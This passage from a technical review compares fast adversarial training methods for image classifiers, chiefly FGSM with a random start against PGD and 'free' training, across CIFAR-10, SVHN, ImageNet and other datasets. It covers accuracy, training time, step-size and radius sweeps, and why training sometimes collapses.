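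Li and colleagues objected that the claim of equality relied on an undertrained baseline. They say that Wong and colleagues compared FGSM-RS only with the original PGD results. This overlooks the retrained PGD run, although its 40 epochs on a cyclic schedule may also have been too few for PGD to reach its best robust accuracy. They cite a follow-up paper by Rice, Wong and Kolter, which showed that PGD training improves considerably with a stepwise learning rate and early stopping. In Li and colleagues' experiments, with a schedule of up to 100 epochs, PGD reached 51.74% robust accuracy and FGSM-RS 46.14%, with almost identical clean accuracy. FGSM-RS could not use the longer schedule because it collapsed before the end.

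The table compares these results with others under the same test attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attacked only 1,000 test images, so their figures have an additional sampling error of about 1.6 points.

| Source | Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, FGSM-RS / PGD | Robust accuracy, FGSM-RS / PGD | PGD's lead in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 83.81% / 82.46% | 46.06% / 50.69% | 4.6 points |
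| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 84.32% / 81.88% | 45.10% / 50.04% | 4.9 points |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 83.41% / 83.43% | 46.14% / 51.74% | 5.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet 34-10 | 85.21% / 85.27% | 46.36% / 54.10% | 7.7 points |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet 34-10 | 55.71% / 61.92% | 27.50% / 26.60% | −0.9 points |
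| Li and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 48.31% / 45.34% | 19.96% / 21.62% | 1.7 points |

Three groups with different PGD settings found a gap of about five points on the same small network, so tuning is unlikely to explain it. The gap grew on the wider network because PGD gained 2.4 points from the extra capacity and FGSM-RS gained only 0.2. On CIFAR-100, however, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, FGSM-RS was slightly more robust but lost six points of clean accuracy.

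A second attack step closes much of the gap but requires three passes per update instead of two. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, two-step PGD training reached 48.43%, about two thirds of the way from FGSM-RS to ten-step PGD.

The original claim still has considerable support. FGSM-RS achieved about 91% of the robust accuracy of the retrained PGD-7 network, although most researchers had expected it to provide no robustness. Wong and colleagues found smaller differences on other datasets. On MNIST, under PGD at ε = 0.3, FGSM-RS scored 88.77% and PGD training 89.90%, with the same clean accuracy. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM-RS reached 43.43% and "free" training 43.28%, although "free" training was 3.5 points more accurate on clean images.

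Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared performed almost equally well at small radii, up to ε = 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. Those methods included zero-start FGSM, so at these radii one-step training performs about as well as PGD even without a random start.

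## Timing measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, PGD training gives a more robust network than FGSM-RS, so the case for FGSM-RS rests on the time it saves. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, and they compare this with about 10 hours for "free" training and 80 hours for PGD-7. Much of the difference comes from changes that have nothing to do with the attack. For all these methods, the training time is roughly

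$$T = E \times p \times s$$

where E is the number of epochs, p is the number of forward-backward passes per image in each epoch, and s is the time that one pass over the whole training set takes. The attack determines p. The learning-rate schedule mainly affects E, while the network, arithmetic, hardware and software all affect s. Because the factors multiply, a total speed-up divides into a separate factor for each change.

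### Where the saving on CIFAR-10 came from

The slow baseline is the public PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues. Wong and colleagues timed it on their own hardware, a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, and calculated a training time of 4,966 minutes (83 hours) for 205 epochs. With the cyclic schedule, mixed precision and a smaller network, PGD-7 took 68.8 minutes, which is about 72 times faster. Replacing the seven attack steps with one step from a random start cut this to 12.2 minutes, a further speedup of 5.7 times.

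| Change | Before | After | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter schedule for PGD-7 | 205 epochs | 40 epochs | 5.1 |
| Smaller network, mixed precision and new code | 1,456 seconds per epoch | 103 seconds per epoch | 14.1 |
| One attack step instead of seven | 103 seconds per epoch | 24 seconds per epoch | 4.2 |
| Shorter schedule for FGSM-RS | 40 epochs | 30 epochs | 1.3 |
| All changes together | 4,966 minutes | 12.2 minutes | 408 |

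The one-step attack therefore accounts for a factor of about 4 in a total speedup of about 400, which matches the reduction from eight passes per update to two. The random start adds no measurable time. With a step size of 8/255, the zero-start runs took 12.37 minutes and the random-start runs took 12.33.

The largest factor in the table, 14.1, combines several changes that Wong and colleagues did not time separately on CIFAR-10. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports training times that can be used to estimate how much of the factor comes from the network. It compares an 18-layer ResNet with a 28-layer residual network of ten times the usual width, both trained on the same machine. Training with ten PGD steps took 1.23 hours on the small network and 8.49 hours on the wide one, a ratio of 6.9. The ratio was 7.0 for "free" training and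 7.6 for FGSM-RS.

The network of Mądry and colleagues has the same width and a few more layers, so switching to the small network probably made training at least 7 times faster. That leaves a factor of about 2 for mixed precision and the move from TensorFlow to PyTorch.

In the README of their code, Wong and colleagues say that mixed precision and cyclic learning rates can speed up PGD training on CIFAR-10 by almost two orders of magnitude, from about 3.5 days to just over an hour. They do not mention there that they also used a smaller network. With the original wide network, the two techniques would probably make training closer to 10 times faster than 70.

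The smaller network is also less accurate. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, PGD training took longer on the wide network but gave 85.00% clean accuracy and 53.53% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 80.13% and 48.94% on the small one. FGSM-RS took only 1.67 hours on the wide network, but the resulting model had 0.00% robust accuracy.

Their timings on the small network agree well with the original ones. Running the released FGSM-RS code for 30 epochs on an NVIDIA V100 data-centre GPU took them 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. Training with ten PGD steps took 5.6 times as long, close to the factor of 5.5 expected from the number of passes (11 against 2).

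### Time to 45% robust accuracy

The 12.2-minute and 68.8-minute runs ended at different accuracies, which makes their times hard to compare. The DAWNBench competition avoids this problem by measuring time to accuracy, the time a system needs to reach a set accuracy on held-out data. Coleman, Kang and colleagues explain in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) that time per epoch alone doesn't measure how good the finished network is. They found that time to accuracy varies little between repeated runs of the same system.

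Wong and colleagues set the target at 45% robust accuracy, about the level of the earlier PGD-7 and "free" networks. They trained networks with each method for many different numbers of epochs, fitting the cyclic schedule to each length and averaging three runs, then picked the shortest schedule that reached the target. All three methods used the same small network, mixed precision and the same processor.

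| Method | Epochs | Passes per epoch | Seconds per epoch | Seconds per pass | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 2 | 25.36 | 12.68 | 6.34 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 104.94 | 13.12 | 17.49 |
| "Free" (m = 8) | 80 | 1 | 13.08 | 13.08 | 17.44 |

The time per pass differs by less than 4% between the methods, so the total time depends almost entirely on the number of passes. FGSM-RS needed 30 passes per training image, while "free" training and PGD-7 each needed 80. On equal terms, FGSM-RS was about 2.8 times faster than either. Compared with the older code on the same processor, the same 6.34-minute run appears 106 times faster than "free" training and 783 times faster than PGD-7.

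With the original code and schedules, "free" training took 674 minutes on Wong and colleagues' hardware, about a seventh of the time for PGD-7. It lost that speed advantage in this comparison because the cyclic schedule cut PGD-7 from 205 epochs to 10 but "free" training only from 205 to 80.

The comparison depends heavily on the 45% target, which is close to the highest robust accuracy FGSM-RS reached in these experiments. That was 46.06%, and it took 30 epochs and about twice the time. PGD-7 reached 50.69% when trained for 40 epochs, so it could have met a target of 48%, while FGSM-RS could not. The timings also exclude the trial runs that Wong and colleagues used to find the best peak learning rate and the shortest schedule for each method.

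A longer run did not make "free" training more competitive. After 96 epochs, which took 20.91 minutes, it reached 46.18% robust accuracy, almost the same as FGSM-RS after 12.17 minutes. Its clean accuracy was 78.38%, compared with 83.81% for FGSM-RS. Huang and colleagues found a larger difference in robust accuracy. Their 80-epoch "free" run took 0.33 hours and reached 39.02% under 50 PGD steps, seven points below their FGSM-RS run, which took 0.22 hours.

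Stopping a failing run early also saves time, but accuracy is much lower. Wong and colleagues stopped zero-start training when a quick PGD test on one training minibatch showed that robustness was collapsing. These runs took 7.89 minutes on average and reached 38.86% robust accuracy and only 71.14% accuracy on clean images.

### Accuracy and time on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM-RS with the best published version of "free" training, which repeats each minibatch four times. They reran its public code on their own machine with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. The robust accuracies below were measured against PGD attacks with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

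| Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | "Free" (m = 4) | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | "Free" (m = 4) | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

The robust accuracies are within a point of each other at both radii. Wong and colleagues report no repeated runs on ImageNet, so these differences could easily be noise. FGSM-RS took 40 fewer hours to train, but "free" training was more accurate on clean images, by 3.5 points at the smaller radius and 5.0 at the larger.

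The two times also differ in arithmetic. The 12.14 hours are for mixed precision and the 52.20 hours for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Wong and colleagues give the missing combinations in a separate table:

| Method | 32-bit | Mixed precision | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 14.59 hours | 12.14 hours | 17% |
| "Free" (m = 4) | 52.20 hours | 38.76 hours | 26% |

FGSM-RS is 3.2 to 3.6 times faster when both methods use the same numerical precision, compared with 4.3 times based on the headline figures. The 17% saving from 16-bit arithmetic is modest for hardware with dedicated 16-bit circuits. FGSM-RS is not unusual in this, since Coleman and colleagues found that even the fastest DAWNBench entries made poor use of these circuits.

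Most of the remaining advantage comes from the shorter schedule. FGSM-RS made 30 passes per image (15 epochs with two passes each), while "free" training made 92, a factor of 3.1. In 32-bit arithmetic, a pass took 29 minutes on average for FGSM-RS and 34 minutes for "free" training, probably because FGSM-RS used small images in its early epochs. Progressively enlarging the images therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.2, roughly as much as mixed precision.

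### The missing PGD comparison

Wong and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network with PGD, so their ImageNet results do not show how much accuracy FGSM-RS loses compared with multi-step training. Most researchers in 2019 lacked the computing power for such a comparison. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that training a ResNet-50 with 30 PGD steps per update took 92 hours on 64 V100 GPUs. That is nearly 5,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for FGSM-RS.

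Shafahi and colleagues had run a faster version with two PGD steps at ε = 4/255. Training took 10,435 minutes (174 hours) on four NVIDIA P100 processors, compared with 3,016 minutes (50 hours) for "free" training. The two-step PGD network reached 64.1% accuracy on clean images and 36.3% against a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 60.2% and 31.8% for the "free" network. Shafahi and colleagues call this a slight improvement, given that training took more than three times as long.

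The two-step network is also about six points more robust than the FGSM-RS network of Wong and colleagues, and almost nine points more accurate on clean images. It is unclear how much of this is due to the extra attack step, because the PGD run used a much longer schedule with none of the speed techniques. Two-step PGD needs three passes per update, so on the 15-epoch schedule it would take about 18 hours on Wong and colleagues' machine. That run would have been practical and would have tested directly whether the second step is worth the extra 6 hours.

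### "Free" training with the same ImageNet techniques

If the shorter schedule explains most of the time saved, "free" training might be just as fast with it. Wong and colleagues tested this at ε = 4/255 by replacing FGSM-RS with "free" training in their ImageNet program. They kept the cyclic learning rate, progressive image sizes, mixed precision and the change to weight decay, and repeated each minibatch three times instead of four.

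They first ran "free" training for 15 epochs, counting every replay, which is half the computation of FGSM-RS, and then for 30 epochs to match it. The table shows their results with an attack step of 5/255, which did slightly better than 4/255, alongside those of the two main methods.

| Method | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" (m = 3), fast techniques | 15 | 50.48% | 22.25% |
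| "Free" (m = 3), fast techniques | 30 | 50.48% | 27.81% |
| FGSM-RS, fast techniques | 30 | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| "Free" (m = 4), original schedule | 92 | 60.42% | 31.08% |

With equal computation, FGSM-RS was 2.4 points more robust and 5 points more accurate on clean images. However, the clean accuracies for 15 and 30 epochs are identical to two decimal places at both step sizes. Separate training runs are very unlikely to match this closely. Someone probably copied the figures from one row to another, so the clean accuracy of the 30-epoch runs is uncertain.

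Wong and colleagues do not claim from this test that "free" training is incompatible with the techniques, and they say that more epochs might recover its original accuracy or improve on it. ImageNet was too large for them to search over settings as they had on CIFAR-10, where "free" training needed a peak learning rate five times lower than FGSM-RS. The test shows the effect of swapping one method for the other without retuning, and "free" training could well do better if tuned.

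Huang and colleagues compared FGSM-RS and "free" training more evenly, using long schedules for both. They ran FGSM-RS for 90 epochs and "free" training for 45 epochs with four replays, so each made 180 passes per image, and they chose the better of two learning-rate schedules for each method. On a ResNet-50 with two V100 GPUs, FGSM-RS took 115.0 hours and "free" training took 108.3. At ε = 2/255, FGSM-RS had higher clean accuracy (67.83% against 65.81%) and higher accuracy under 50 PGD steps (45.56% against 43.34%).

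With equal computation, FGSM-RS is no faster than "free" training but can give a better network. At the larger radius, ε = 4/255, however, its robust accuracy collapsed to 0.13%, while "free" training kept 25.46%. The 15-epoch schedule of Wong and colleagues had avoided a collapse at this radius, but at the smaller radius its clean accuracy was about 7 points lower than that of the 90-epoch run, and its robust accuracy about 2 points lower.

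### Comparing times across hardware and code

Wall-clock times are only meaningful to within about 10%, even on one machine. The perturbation radius doesn't affect the amount of computation, yet Huang and colleagues' 90-epoch FGSM-RS runs on ResNet-50 took 115.0 hours at one radius and 103.6 at the other. Times from different laboratories can agree about as closely when they run the same code. Shafahi and colleagues timed "free" training on CIFAR-10 at 785 minutes and PGD-7 at 5,418, while Wong and colleagues ran the public code on their own processor and got 674 and 4,966. This variation is far too small to explain speed-ups of 70 or 400 times, but a 10% difference between two fast methods means very little.

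Changing the network and hardware can make a much larger difference. According to *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, a summary by the Stanford team that ran the competition, the time to train a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 2 hours 31 minutes to 2 minutes 54 seconds, a 52-fold speed-up. The slow run used one P100 processor, and the fast one used a different network and eight V100s. These times are for the whole system, so a user can't tell from them which part to copy.

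The same problem affects the claim by Wong and colleagues that their times roughly match those of fast standard training. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) describes a standard ImageNet run that took a quarter as long as FGSM-RS, on hardware that predates the RTX 2080 Ti. A fairer comparison is a standard run on the same 15-epoch schedule and the same four processors, which would take about 6 hours instead of 12 because it needs half as many passes.

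To avoid these difficulties, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods in a single code base for *FastAT Benchmark*. On CIFAR-10, they used every method to train the same 18-layer network for 100 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule. They kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a late collapse did not ruin a run, and averaged results over three seeds. They applied weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights instead of their final values, and reported PGD training both with and without it.

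| Method | Training time | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 1,902 seconds | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| "Free" | 1,979 seconds | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% |
| PGD | 6,954 seconds | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 seconds | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

PGD training took 3.7 times as long as FGSM-RS, close to the factor of 4.2 per epoch that Wong and colleagues measured. PGD with weight averaging was about 7 points more robust than FGSM-RS and nearly 5 points more accurate on clean images. Without weight averaging, PGD was only about a point more robust, so averaging, which added 1% to the training time, improved robustness more than switching from FGSM-RS to PGD did. FGSM-RS results also varied far more between seeds than those of the other methods, so a user may have to train it several times to get a good network, which would reduce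 the time saved.

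## Sweeps of step size and perturbation radius

Most of the CIFAR-10 results above come from one setting of FGSM-RS, with a step size of 10/255 and a radius of 8/255. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the method's robust accuracy varied unusually widely between seeds, which could be because this setting is close to one where training fails. A sweep can test this by changing either the step size or the radius in small increments while everything else stays fixed.

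### Step size at a radius of 8/255

Wong and colleagues trained FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 with step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, for 30 epochs with three seeds per step size. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, where it reached 46.06%. It was no higher at larger step sizes, and above 11/255 it was 0%.

The best step in the sweep is only about 10% smaller than the largest one that works, and overshooting is much riskier than undershooting. A step of 8/255 lowers robust accuracy by two points, to 44.01%, while a step of 12/255 reduces it from about 46% to zero. Someone unsure of the right step for a new problem would therefore do better to guess low.

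Clean accuracy again does not reveal the failure. At a step size of 16/255, the network had no robustness, but its clean accuracy was 86.05%, about two points higher than at the recommended step size. Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to large steps pushing the perturbations to the boundary of the ball. Stopping the 16/255 runs early raised robust accuracy to 40.38%, which is still lower than a step size of 8/255 gives without early stopping.

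They measured this curve on the test images, so they chose the step size on the same images they used to report accuracy. This makes the 46.06% optimistic, though probably only slightly, because accuracy rose steadily towards the peak. The time spent on the search is a larger concern, since the method's main advantage is speed. If they tried every whole-number step, the sweep took 48 runs of about 12 minutes each, or nearly 10 hours, compared with 69 minutes for one PGD-7 run on the same machine.

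### Radius on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues tested only one radius on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested radii from 1/255 to 16/255. They trained five networks with each method at each radius and attacked each network at the radius used to train it. They kept the 30-epoch schedule and the recommended step size of α = 1.25ε, so the step size grew with the radius.

Zero-start FGSM worked up to a radius of 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, and at 10/255 FGSM-RS had 0% robust accuracy. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is therefore one of only three whole-number radii in the sweep (7/255, 8/255 and 9/255) at which FGSM-RS works and zero-start FGSM doesn't. A comparison at 6/255 would have shown little difference between the two methods, and at 10/255 both would have failed.

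Training fails at about the same step size in both sweeps. In the radius sweep, where α = 1.25ε, the step is 11.25/255 at the largest radius that works and 12.5/255 at the first that fails. The limit in the step-size sweep is about 11/255. This suggests that the absolute size of the step matters more than its ratio to the radius, although the match could be partly luck, since the peak learning rate was 0.3 in one sweep and 0.2 in the other. The radius sweep tests only the rule α = 1.25ε, so a shorter step might have avoided the collapse at 10/255, but it would also have weakened the training attack.

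At 16/255, twice the usual radius, methods that use more attack steps fail as well. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM | 73.76 ± 7.4% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 72.18 ± 3.7% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| "Free" (m = 8) | 48.10 ± 9.83% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Two-step PGD | 68.65 ± 5.83% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
| Ten-step PGD | 60.28 ± 0.50% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

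The standard deviation for two-step PGD is larger than the mean, so some of its five runs must have stayed robust while others collapsed. A second attack step therefore makes collapse less likely at this radius but does not prevent it.

Early stopping raised FGSM-RS to 22.24%, which is 8.4 points below the 30.65% that ten-step PGD reached under the same rule. PGD did better without early stopping, so the gap between the two methods' best results is 11 points, compared with about 5 points at 8/255. FGSM-RS therefore falls further behind at large radii even when early stopping prevents the collapse.

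Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried zero-start FGSM with GradAlign, a penalty that encourages the input gradient to keep the same direction throughout the ball. This reached 28.88% at 16/255 without early stopping, which suggests that using a single gradient step is not the only problem. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

### Radius on SVHN

On SVHN, the house-number dataset, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 15 epochs at radii from 1/255 to 12/255. They increased the radius gradually from zero over the first five epochs because otherwise some networks ended up predicting the same class for every image.

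On SVHN, FGSM-RS matched the other methods up to a radius of 4/255 but collapsed in all five runs at 8/255 with a step of 10/255. That step, which Wong and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10 at the same radius, is therefore too large for SVHN, at least on this schedule.

The collapsed networks classify clean images accurately. Their clean accuracy at 8/255 was 95.38%, close to the 96.00% from ordinary training and well above the 91.92% from ten-step PGD. At 12/255, FGSM-RS still had 94.70% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy, while ten-step PGD kept 38.32% robust accuracy. All five "free" networks ended up always predicting the most common digit at 12/255, which gives 18.5% on both measures. Judged by robust accuracy alone, they therefore did better than FGSM-RS.

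### Radius on ImageNet

On ImageNet, zero-start FGSM had held up at least as well as FGSM-RS at 2/255 and 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion extended the test to 6/255 on the same 15-epoch schedule:

| Method at ε = 6/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM | 51.5% | 20.6% |
| FGSM-RS | 36.6% | 0.1% |
| Zero-start FGSM with GradAlign | 51.5% | 20.3% |

FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs, while training was still on the smallest images, and did not recover in the remaining twelve. Its clean accuracy was also 15 points lower than that of zero-start FGSM. This is the opposite of the usual result on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where FGSM-RS collapses at larger radii than zero-start FGSM does.

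The two methods differed in step size as well as starting point. FGSM-RS took a step of 7.5/255, following the rule α = 1.25ε, while zero-start FGSM took a step of 6/255. The larger step may have caused the collapse, and a run of FGSM-RS with a step of 6/255 would have tested this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained only one network with each method, because repeating ImageNet runs took too much compute. Their result shows that FGSM-RS can fail where zero-start FGSM succeeds, but one run of each is not enough to show that it usually does.

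Results on a smaller dataset, Tiny ImageNet (100,000 training images, each 64 pixels wide, in 200 classes), give some support to their finding. With an 18-layer ResNet at 8/255, *SORA* reports 0.05 ± 0.07% accuracy under ten PGD steps for FGSM-RS and 5.75 ± 8.13% for zero-start FGSM. These figures suggest that one of the zero-start runs kept its robustness while every FGSM-RS run collapsed.

The radii reported for FGSM-RS in the sweep by Andriushchenko and Flammarion give a rough idea of how the limit varies between datasets:

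| Dataset | Works at | Step | Collapses at | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9/255 | 11.25/255 | 10/255 | 12.5/255 |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 5/255 | 6/255 | 7.5/255 |

The exact limits for SVHN and ImageNet could be anywhere between the two radii shown. Even so, a step of 10/255 is safe only on CIFAR-10, the dataset Wong and colleagues used to choose it. The limit also depends on how long training lasts, since Huang and colleagues' 90-epoch ImageNet run collapsed at 4/255.

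### Attack sizes that a collapsed network resists

*SORA* sweeps the attack size on finished networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table compares a zero-start FGSM network that had collapsed with an FGSM-RS network that had not. It gives their accuracy at each attack size in the first column.

| Attack size | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | FGSM-RS network, FGSM | FGSM-RS network, PGD |
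|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 72.47% | 71.76% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.77% | 62.72% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 49.29% | 41.89% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 38.17% | 24.40% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 30.17% | 10.64% |

Larger attacks steadily reduce the accuracy of the FGSM-RS network. The collapsed network, however, is much more accurate under FGSM at 5/255 than at 3/255. Its accuracy at 5/255 is 91.33%, higher than the roughly 84% that such networks score on clean images. Someone who tested it only with FGSM at 5/255 would think it extremely robust. But PGD can make it misclassify almost every image with perturbations within 3/255.

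The pattern continues when the image is moved against the sign of the gradient, which should reduce the loss. Accuracy was high for a move of 2/255 and low for one of 6/255. *SORA* also maps the loss around images from CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets. All the collapsed networks had a bump of high loss near the original image that flattened out further along the FGSM direction. The loss had no such regular shape in networks with ordinary training.

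An earlier measurement by Wong and colleagues is consistent with this. They ran PGD on a robust CIFAR-10 network and a collapsed one, and compared how much it changed each pixel value. On the robust network most changes were close to the limit of ±8/255, while on the collapsed one more of them fell between zero and the limit.

*SORA* calls the pattern epsilon overfitting and attributes it to training with a fixed, fairly large step. If the attack always moves an image the same distance, the network can reduce its training loss by classifying images correctly at that distance while leaving the points in between vulnerable. In support of this, FGSM accuracy peaks at a larger attack size when the training radius is larger.

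The peak doesn't fall exactly at the training radius, however. Zero-start networks trained at 8/255 averaged 69.65% under FGSM at 8/255, well below the 91.33% at 5/255 in the table. The networks seem to have distorted the loss over a range of distances rather than at a single distance.

### A step that adapts to the loss

The remedy proposed in *SORA* is a one-step training method, also called SORA, that sets the step from a measurement of how the loss bends. Let g be the gradient at the random start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. If the loss along the attack direction is a parabola, its slope changes at a constant rate, from ‖g‖₁ (the sum of the absolute gradient entries) at the start to p·g′ after the step. The slope reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at

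$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}}$$

If the slope halves over the step, the maximum is at twice the step's length from the starting point. If the slope becomes equally steep downwards, the maximum is at half the step's length, and the full step returns the loss to its starting value. If the slope has not fallen, the formula gives no maximum ahead, and the method uses the largest step allowed.

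In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with the constant 0.02, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It averages the slope ratio over recent minibatches and caps α* at 2ε. It then draws a separate random step size between zero and α* for each pixel value.

The resulting step sizes depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, α* stayed at its cap of 16/255 after a few early minibatches. Staying at the cap with a numerator of 0.02 requires the average slope after the step to be at least 68% of the slope before it, so the loss curved only slightly. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, the method repeatedly shortened the step.

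The PathMNIST ablation in *SORA* gives more support to choosing the right step size than to varying it, although the paper presents variety as the key to avoiding collapse. The full method reached 45.56% accuracy under ten PGD steps. Accuracy was 45.35% without the random choice of step for each pixel value, and 17.23% without the adaptive α*. FGSM-RS also produces varied perturbations, but it still collapses in many settings.

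### The recommended step on other datasets and networks

*SORA* uses FGSM-RS as one of its baselines, with a step size of 10/255 and a perturbation radius of 8/255 on every dataset below. It tests the 18-layer PreAct ResNet from the original recipe, a standard 18-layer ResNet, a 28-layer network ten times the usual width (WideResNet-28), and SENet-18, which adds blocks that learn how much to weight each feature. The table gives accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and includes networks trained with two-step PGD for comparison.

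| Dataset | Network | FGSM-RS, clean | FGSM-RS, PGD | Two-step PGD training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 82.61% | 47.16 ± 0.35% | 46.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 78.90% | 15.95 ± 21.98% | 46.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | SENet-18 | 77.91% | 31.00 ± 21.87% | 47.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 84.12% | 0.06 ± 0.07% | 46.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 52.70% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 24.96% |
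| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 50.51% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 25.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | SENet-18 | 49.62% | 7.87 ± 11.11% | 24.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 48.19% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 26.23% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreAct ResNet-18 | 47.46% | 19.67 ± 0.22% | 19.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 45.92% | 0.05 ± 0.07% | 19.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SENet-18 | 46.41% | 19.02 ± 0.04% | 19.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet-28 | 29.96% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | Not reported |
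| PathMNIST | PreAct ResNet-18 | 60.34% | 1.72 ± 0.95% | 47.50% |
| PathMNIST | ResNet-18 | 30.70% | 2.05 ± 0.21% | 47.46% |

FGSM-RS kept its robustness consistently in three of these fourteen settings. In those three it did about as well as two-step PGD training, with two thirds of the computation per update. In eight settings it collapsed completely, and in the other three the result depended on the seed.

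Where accuracy depends on the seed, almost no individual network performs close to the average. On CIFAR-10 with the ordinary ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.15 ± 20.01%, which is what three runs would give if one reached 42.45% and the other two 0%. SENet-18's 27.49 ± 19.44% is consistent with two successful runs and one that collapsed.

The two 18-layer ResNets differ mainly in the order of operations within each block, but on CIFAR-10 this was enough that FGSM-RS works reliably with one and usually fails with the other. Wong and colleagues used only the PreAct version on CIFAR-10, so their experiments could not have revealed this difference.

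Huang and colleagues also saw FGSM-RS collapse on a wide network on CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues trained a similar network successfully on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The network and dataset therefore don't determine by themselves whether training collapses. Differences in the training schedule or choice of checkpoint may explain the conflicting results.

*SORA* proposes a competing method, which looks better if older methods fail. The paper also did not test FGSM-RS with a shorter step on the harder datasets, arguing that a method is no longer fast if it needs a search for settings on each new dataset.

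It did run such a search for N-FGSM, a closely related method from de Jorge and colleagues. N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a wider range, usually up to 2ε, takes one step of size ε, and does not clip the result to the ball. N-FGSM scored 0.82% under PGD on PathMNIST with a step of 8/255 when the noise range was only ε, as in FGSM-RS. Reducing the step of FGSM-RS from 10/255 to 8/255 might therefore not be enough to make it robust on PathMNIST, although the comparison is inexact because N-FGSM does not clip.

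With the usual noise range, halving N-FGSM's step size from 8/255 to 4/255 raised its accuracy under PGD from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10.

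## Mathematical analysis and direct tests of what the random start does

Wong and colleagues found by experiment that a random start helps, but they could only suggest why. Other researchers have since proposed different reasons and tested them by changing one property of the training perturbations at a time, such as their length or the amount of noise in them.

### Examples from inside the ball

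Wong and colleagues suspected that zero-start FGSM fails because its training examples lie only at the corners of the perturbation ball. On this view, the random start helps by adding examples from the interior, and a step of 2ε causes a collapse because it puts every example back at a corner.

To test the hypothesis with a stronger attack, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with ten-step PGD, but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the ball before training on it. Over five seeds, these networks reached 50.64 ± 0.23% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary ten-step PGD training. Zero-start FGSM, which also trains on corners, ended at 0.00%. A network can therefore become robust throughout the ball without training on any interior examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the important thing is to find a corner with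 high enough loss, which ten steps do more reliably than one.

Moving the perturbations to the corners may have changed them only slightly. The PGD attack in these experiments starts at the clean image and takes steps of ε/5, so a pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after five steps and stays there. Ordinary PGD training therefore probably already uses many examples close to the corners. Since PGD training doesn't collapse at this radius, this makes the original hypothesis even less plausible.

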